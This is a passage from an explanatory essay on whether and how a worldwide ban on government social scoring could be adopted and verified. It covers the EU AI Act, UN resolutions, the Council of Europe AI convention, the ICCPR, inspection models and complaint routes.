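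A worldwide text could reduce this problem by listing a few practices that no national law may authorise, such as deducting points for peaceful protest or punishing people for a relative's score, and using general wording for the rest. The Omnibus shows that legislators can be this specific. Its new ban on sexual images explains when a supplier is responsible for what a system produces, and is far more detailed than the article on scoring.

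### Is it mostly a symbol?

*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal study, describes the prohibitions as a "quasi-constitutional" display of the EU's political values to the rest of the world, but argues that the display is undermined. The criticism has some force for social scoring. No EU government was rating its citizens' whole lives when the ban passed, so prohibiting that did not require any of them to change what they were doing. Older laws had already dealt with several of the systems that did exist, including the Dutch neighbourhood checks and the tax authority's blacklist.

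The ban adds to those laws because it applies when a company puts a system on the market, before the system has harmed anyone. It also protects people whom discrimination law does not. A rule against treating people worse for their religion or ethnic origin does not help someone whose benefits stop because they lack an internet connection. The European Commission gives the lack of a connection as an example of irrelevant data in fraud scoring.

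The ban's defenders can also argue that there will be few cases if a ban succeeds, because nobody will build the forbidden system. That may explain the lack of city-wide points schemes, but there would also be few cases if no European city had ever wanted one. The benefit models are a fairer test because governments clearly want them. If regulators examine these models and make agencies remove irrelevant data, the ban will have changed a practice that officials would otherwise have kept.

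## How could a worldwide ban be adopted, and who would check it?

The bans in Europe, Texas and Kazakhstan apply only within their borders. Since 2018, a coalition of campaigners, the UN's human rights chief and many Nobel laureates have asked for something wider. No government appears to have formally proposed a draft treaty against social scoring.

### Who has asked for a ban

The earliest proposal is in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a coalition of civil society groups announced at a conference of privacy regulators in Brussels. The guidelines' rule against "unitary scoring" would bar national governments from keeping a "general-purpose score" on their residents. The guidelines were intended for adoption in national law and international agreements.

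The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) deliberately leaves companies out of the ban on scoring. It accepts that private firms might create similar scores, but argues that competition and regulation could restrain them, while nothing could counterbalance a score assigned by a government.

The rule doesn't mention AI, so it could cover scores that officials calculate without AI. But it would have missed the best-known cases, because China has no national score for individuals and the city of Rongcheng ran its own scheme.

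In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on states to ban social scoring by governments. Her office's report, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2021), is stricter on social scoring than on live facial recognition in public places, for which she wanted only a moratorium until authorities could show that the technology was accurate and lawful. Her office cited a submission from the EU, a study for the Council of Europe and UNESCO's draft Recommendation of June 2021, so the idea seems to have been circulating among a few institutions.

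The report's one sentence on scoring does not make clear whether scoring is wrong because it discriminates or because it is disproportionate. Disproportion is the better argument. A city that deducts five points from everyone who drops litter treats rich and poor alike, but refusing someone a loan for littering may still be unreasonable. Bachelet formally recommended that each state explicitly ban any use of AI that cannot comply with "international human rights law", but she did not propose a treaty.

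The best-known campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They urge governments to agree on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

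Social scoring is a minor part of this campaign. The organisers list it with mass surveillance as one example of a possible red line, but they do not endorse any specific red line. Participants at workshops in five countries kept raising the same six dangers, none of which was social scoring: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

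Less than four weeks before the end-of-2026 deadline, there have been meetings but apparently no negotiations. By late July, the organisers could cite contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and a UNESCO working group on red lines. Their detailed plan was always more modest than the headline goal. They hoped for a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers by the end of the year, either of which would only have started talks on a treaty.

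### What the General Assembly could do

A General Assembly resolution is the quickest route, since sponsors can get one adopted in a few months. It usually needs a majority of the members voting, or two-thirds on questions the Assembly considers important. It would be a recommendation, so no government would have to obey it.

The UN General Assembly has already come close to Bachelet's position. Its resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls on governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that poses undue risks to human rights. The resolution does not cover military systems. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other countries backed the text, according to UN News (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a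 vote on 21 March 2024.

The wording is almost the same as Bachelet's recommendation but omits her example of social scoring. That may be why nobody insisted on a vote, since any government can claim that its own scoring complies with human rights law.

Consensus has since become harder to get. Resolution 80/215, a later text on human rights and digital technologies, covers subjects from AI to encryption. Earlier versions had passed by consensus, but in 2025 this one needed a committee vote, which it won by 169 to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to ISHR, a human rights group based in Geneva. With that margin, sponsors could add an explicit call to ban social scoring, lose many votes and still win. A resolution on a single use of AI would also have a precedent, since the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) deals only with AI in the command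 systems of nuclear weapons.

The red lines campaign cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as proof that governments can set a global norm, but the declaration is non-binding and replaced a proposed treaty. France and Germany proposed the treaty, which would have banned reproductive cloning, in 2001. Hardly any government wanted to allow cloned babies, but governments could not agree on whether to ban cloning for medical research too. After more than three years they settled for the declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Talks on social scoring could easily go the same way, with every government against a single score for a person's whole life but no agreement about credit ratings or benefit checks.

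### What a treaty would take

A UNESCO convention, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast, would take much longer. UNESCO's General Conference meets every two years, and it normally orders a draft at one session and votes on it at a later one. If members ordered a convention on social scoring in 2027, they could adopt it in 2029 at the earliest. For example, members ordered UNESCO's convention on cultural diversity in 2003 and adopted it in 2005. It came into force in 2007, after 30 states had ratified it. Some governments would also ask why an organisation for education, science and culture should regulate tax offices and courts.

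Governments could instead negotiate a separate treaty through the General Assembly, as they did on cybercrime. The Assembly voted in December 2019 to start those negotiations and adopted the convention five years later. Digital Watch's *Third committee of the UN passes 8 resolutions* reports that the Third Committee approved it without a vote, although some delegations warned against using it to justify human rights abuses. A social scoring treaty would carry a similar risk, because governments that score their residents would help write it and could hold out for an exception for anything national law allows.

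A group of willing states could adopt a ban faster. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to ban anti-personnel mines, and 14 months later more than 120 countries signed a treaty. It came into force in 1999, and most countries have joined it, though the United States, Russia and China have not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

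The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join too.

The convention does not ban social scoring. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses are incompatible, and it must consider banning them but need not do so. A government could keep a social scoring scheme by concluding that it was compatible with human rights. The convention also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

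Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The others include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification in late October, by the EU on 15 May. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five parties must ratify the treaty, including three member states of the Council of Europe, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. If the last of these arrived in December 2026, the treaty would come into force on 1 April 2027.

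When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply it to companies through its AI Act, which does ban social scoring. Other parties can choose weaker measures for companies. The convention would probably lead to a scoring ban only in countries that already wanted one, but it would give their regulators a forum to share what they learn.

### Does existing law already forbid it?

More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes "general comments" on what its articles mean. The committee could declare in such a comment that general social scores violate the Covenant, and governments would not have to ratify anything. The comment would not be binding, but it would interpret binding obligations, and judges sometimes rely on these comments.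 The committee's comment on the right to peaceful assembly took about two years. Its comment on privacy dates from 1988, before the web existed.

A comment against scoring could rest on three articles. Article 17 protects privacy. Under OHCHR's reading, a law must set out in detail when officials may interfere with it, and any interference must be necessary, proportionate to a legitimate aim and the least intrusive option available. OHCHR also reads it as calling on governments to consider the combined effects of separate measures that interact. This is especially relevant to social scoring, because each consequence of a low score may look minor on its own. A person who loses a discount, a loan and a place in a housing queue has a much stronger complaint than someone who loses only the discount.

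Article 12 protects freedom of movement, which travel bans restrict. Governments may restrict movement by law where this is necessary for public order or the rights of others, including creditors. As under the EU's rule, a travel ban would be easier to justify for a debtor who was hiding money than for one who had none.

Article 26 guarantees equality before the law, including for people of different political opinions, wealth or social origin. Meritown's penalties for petitioning and its unequal treatment of rural residents would be hard to defend under it.

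The Covenant has a large advantage over a ban modelled on the EU's, because it applies whether officials use AI, a spreadsheet or a notebook. It also requires states to protect people from companies, so it can cover private scores. Its weakness is that any government can argue that its own scheme is proportionate. Under an absolute ban, a government could argue only about whether its scheme was social scoring.

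| Route | Votes needed | Who must obey | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Majority of those voting, sometimes two-thirds | Nobody | Months |
| UNESCO convention | Two-thirds of those voting | States that ratify | 2029 at the earliest, then ratifications |
| Separate treaty through the UN | Whatever the negotiators agree, ideally consensus | States that ratify | About five years, then ratifications |
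| Treaty among willing states | Agreement among those taking part | States that ratify | One to three years |
| New reading of the Covenant | Majority of the 18 experts, who prefer consensus | Parties remain bound by the Covenant itself | About two years |

### Why IAEA-style inspection fits badly

The red lines campaign suggests that a technical body modelled on the IAEA could verify compliance. This makes some sense for rules on what frontier models may do, but very little for social scoring, partly because scoring needs little computing power.

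Suppose a city the size of Rongcheng, with 740,000 adult residents, checked each of them every night against all 389 rules in Meritown's book.

740,000 × 389 ≈ 290 million checks

Even if each check took 1,000 operations, an ordinary laptop could finish within minutes, and no satellite or electricity meter would reveal it. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations needs about 350 trillion times as much computing.

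Inspectors who did get into the building would see ordinary administration, because cities have good reasons to keep records of fines, taxes, benefits and court orders. The same records can feed a scoring scheme. The violation lies in how officials connect them, for instance when a parking fine affects a school application. An inspector would learn more from the city's regulations, staff instructions and refusal letters than from its computers.

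Liu and Rona-Tas used roughly this method when they studied Meritown. They found out which groups the city penalised most, which they could not have learned by counting its servers.

This method depends on documents and on people who can talk freely, so it works less well for secretive systems such as SyRI and the French benefits score. A useful ban would therefore require governments to notify the people they score and to publish the rules. OHCHR recommended something similar in 2021, including public registers of important AI systems. It also advised states to avoid any system that seriously affects human rights and that outsiders cannot properly audit.

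Human rights law has one body with powers like those of the IAEA. Under a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, a team of international experts can visit any place of detention in the roughly 90 participating countries without a separate invitation. Each country must also set up its own independent visiting body. Even a democracy can obstruct the international visits. In 2022 the experts suspended a trip to Australia because two of its states had blocked their access. A similar arrangement for social scoring could work if national bodies did most of the checking and had the right to see data and code. Scoring would be harder to inspect than prisons, however, because a government can quickly move it to another department.

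### Who would hear about violations?

Social scoring is noticeable mainly through its effects, so the most useful information would come from the people affected. They can already report it through several channels, depending on where they live.

| | China | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports to the Human Rights Committee | Only on Hong Kong and Macau | Yes | Yes |
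| Resident can complain to the committee | No | No | Yes |
| Resident can write to a UN special rapporteur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent court can strike down a scoring law | No | Yes | Yes, under human rights treaties |

A government that is party to the Covenant reports to the committee every few years, often late. The committee's experts question its officials in public and publish recommendations, drawing much of their evidence from campaign groups. China has not ratified the Covenant but reports under several other treaties. In August 2018 UN experts on racial discrimination questioned its delegation about reports of mass detention in Xinjiang, which the officials denied. The review did not close the camps, but it helped to force China to admit within two months that they existed, and China publicly defended them as training centres.

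Individual complaints give one person a ruling. The person must normally have tried the national courts first, and must live in one of the fewer than 120 countries that accept the procedure. The rulings are not enforceable like a court's. In its account of the right to privacy, OHCHR relies on three of them, and their outcomes give an idea of what the procedure can do:

- Nicholas Toonen challenged a law against homosexual acts in the Australian state of Tasmania and won in 1994. The federal parliament overrode the law the same year, and Tasmania repealed it in 1997.
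- A Dutch lawyer's client, Van Hulst, complained in the 1990s about police tapping his phone calls. The committee decided in 2004 that this had not violated his privacy.
- Maharajah Madhewoo objected to identity cards in Mauritius that stored fingerprints. He lost in the national courts, then won in 2021 because the government had not shown that it protected the data well enough. The cards had been introduced in 2013.

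The Mauritian case is the closest to social scoring. It took about eight years, which would be too long for a family that had wrongly lost its benefits.

Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to cover a subject such as privacy or poverty. They can write to governments within weeks and need no treaty to do so, but they can visit a country only if its government invites them. Philip Alston, who covered extreme poverty, sent the Dutch court a written opinion against SyRI in 2019, a few months before the judges struck it down. Monitors who rely on witnesses can put them in danger. Police in China detained Jiang Tianyong, a human rights lawyer, about three months after he met Alston there in 2016, and UN experts feared that the detention was connected to the meeting.

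National courts have the best record of limiting government data systems. Dutch judges ended SyRI throughout the country with a single judgment, which no UN body could have done. In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the state keep its biometric identity scheme for welfare payments, but stopped private companies from requiring customers to use it. Courts can only do this where the government obeys them, so a ban would be easiest to check in countries where people already have other ways to fight a bad score.

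### Is a new ban worth the trouble?

A clear ban would put the burden on officials before they started. Under existing rights law, SyRI's legal basis lasted about six years before a court struck it down, and those affected had no easy way to find out. Some lawyers would still say that existing law is enough, and the Dutch cases are good evidence for that view. A ban may not need a new treaty, because most of the states likely to ratify one are already bound by the Covenant. A firm general comment could deliver much of the same benefit sooner.

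Other governments would object that how they rate their own residents is a domestic matter. India's delegate made the general point while discussing internet shutdowns in a November 2025 debate on digital technologies, saying that UN bodies "should not overlook the mandates of national legislation" (Mangalanandan, 2025, *Explanation of Position on the resolution Promotion and protection of human rights*). The objection is legally weak, because a treaty binds only governments that agree to it and resolutions are not binding. Human rights treaties also exist to limit what states may do to people at home. Scoring also crosses borders when companies sell the technology abroad, which is one reason Bachelet wanted export controls on surveillance tools.

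The objection that governments with scoring schemes would refuse to join is harder to answer. Supporters of a ban can point to the mine treaty, which changed behaviour well beyond its members. The United States never joined but has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, though that partly reflects military choices it had already made. The harm from a low social score is also much harder for journalists to show than a mine injury, which they can photograph.

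China might also join, which could weaken the ban more than staying out would. It accepted UNESCO's statement against social scoring but kept its social credit system. In treaty negotiations, it could support a ban on a single national score for every citizen, which it does not have, and resist any mention of blacklists or penalties for petitioning. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as the lowest common denominator states can agree on. For social scoring, states would probably agree to ban only what no government currently does.

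A more specific treaty with fewer members might do more good, especially in countries that have not yet built a scoring scheme. Officials there could drop a plan more easily than they could dismantle a system with staff, a budget and residents who enjoy its rewards.
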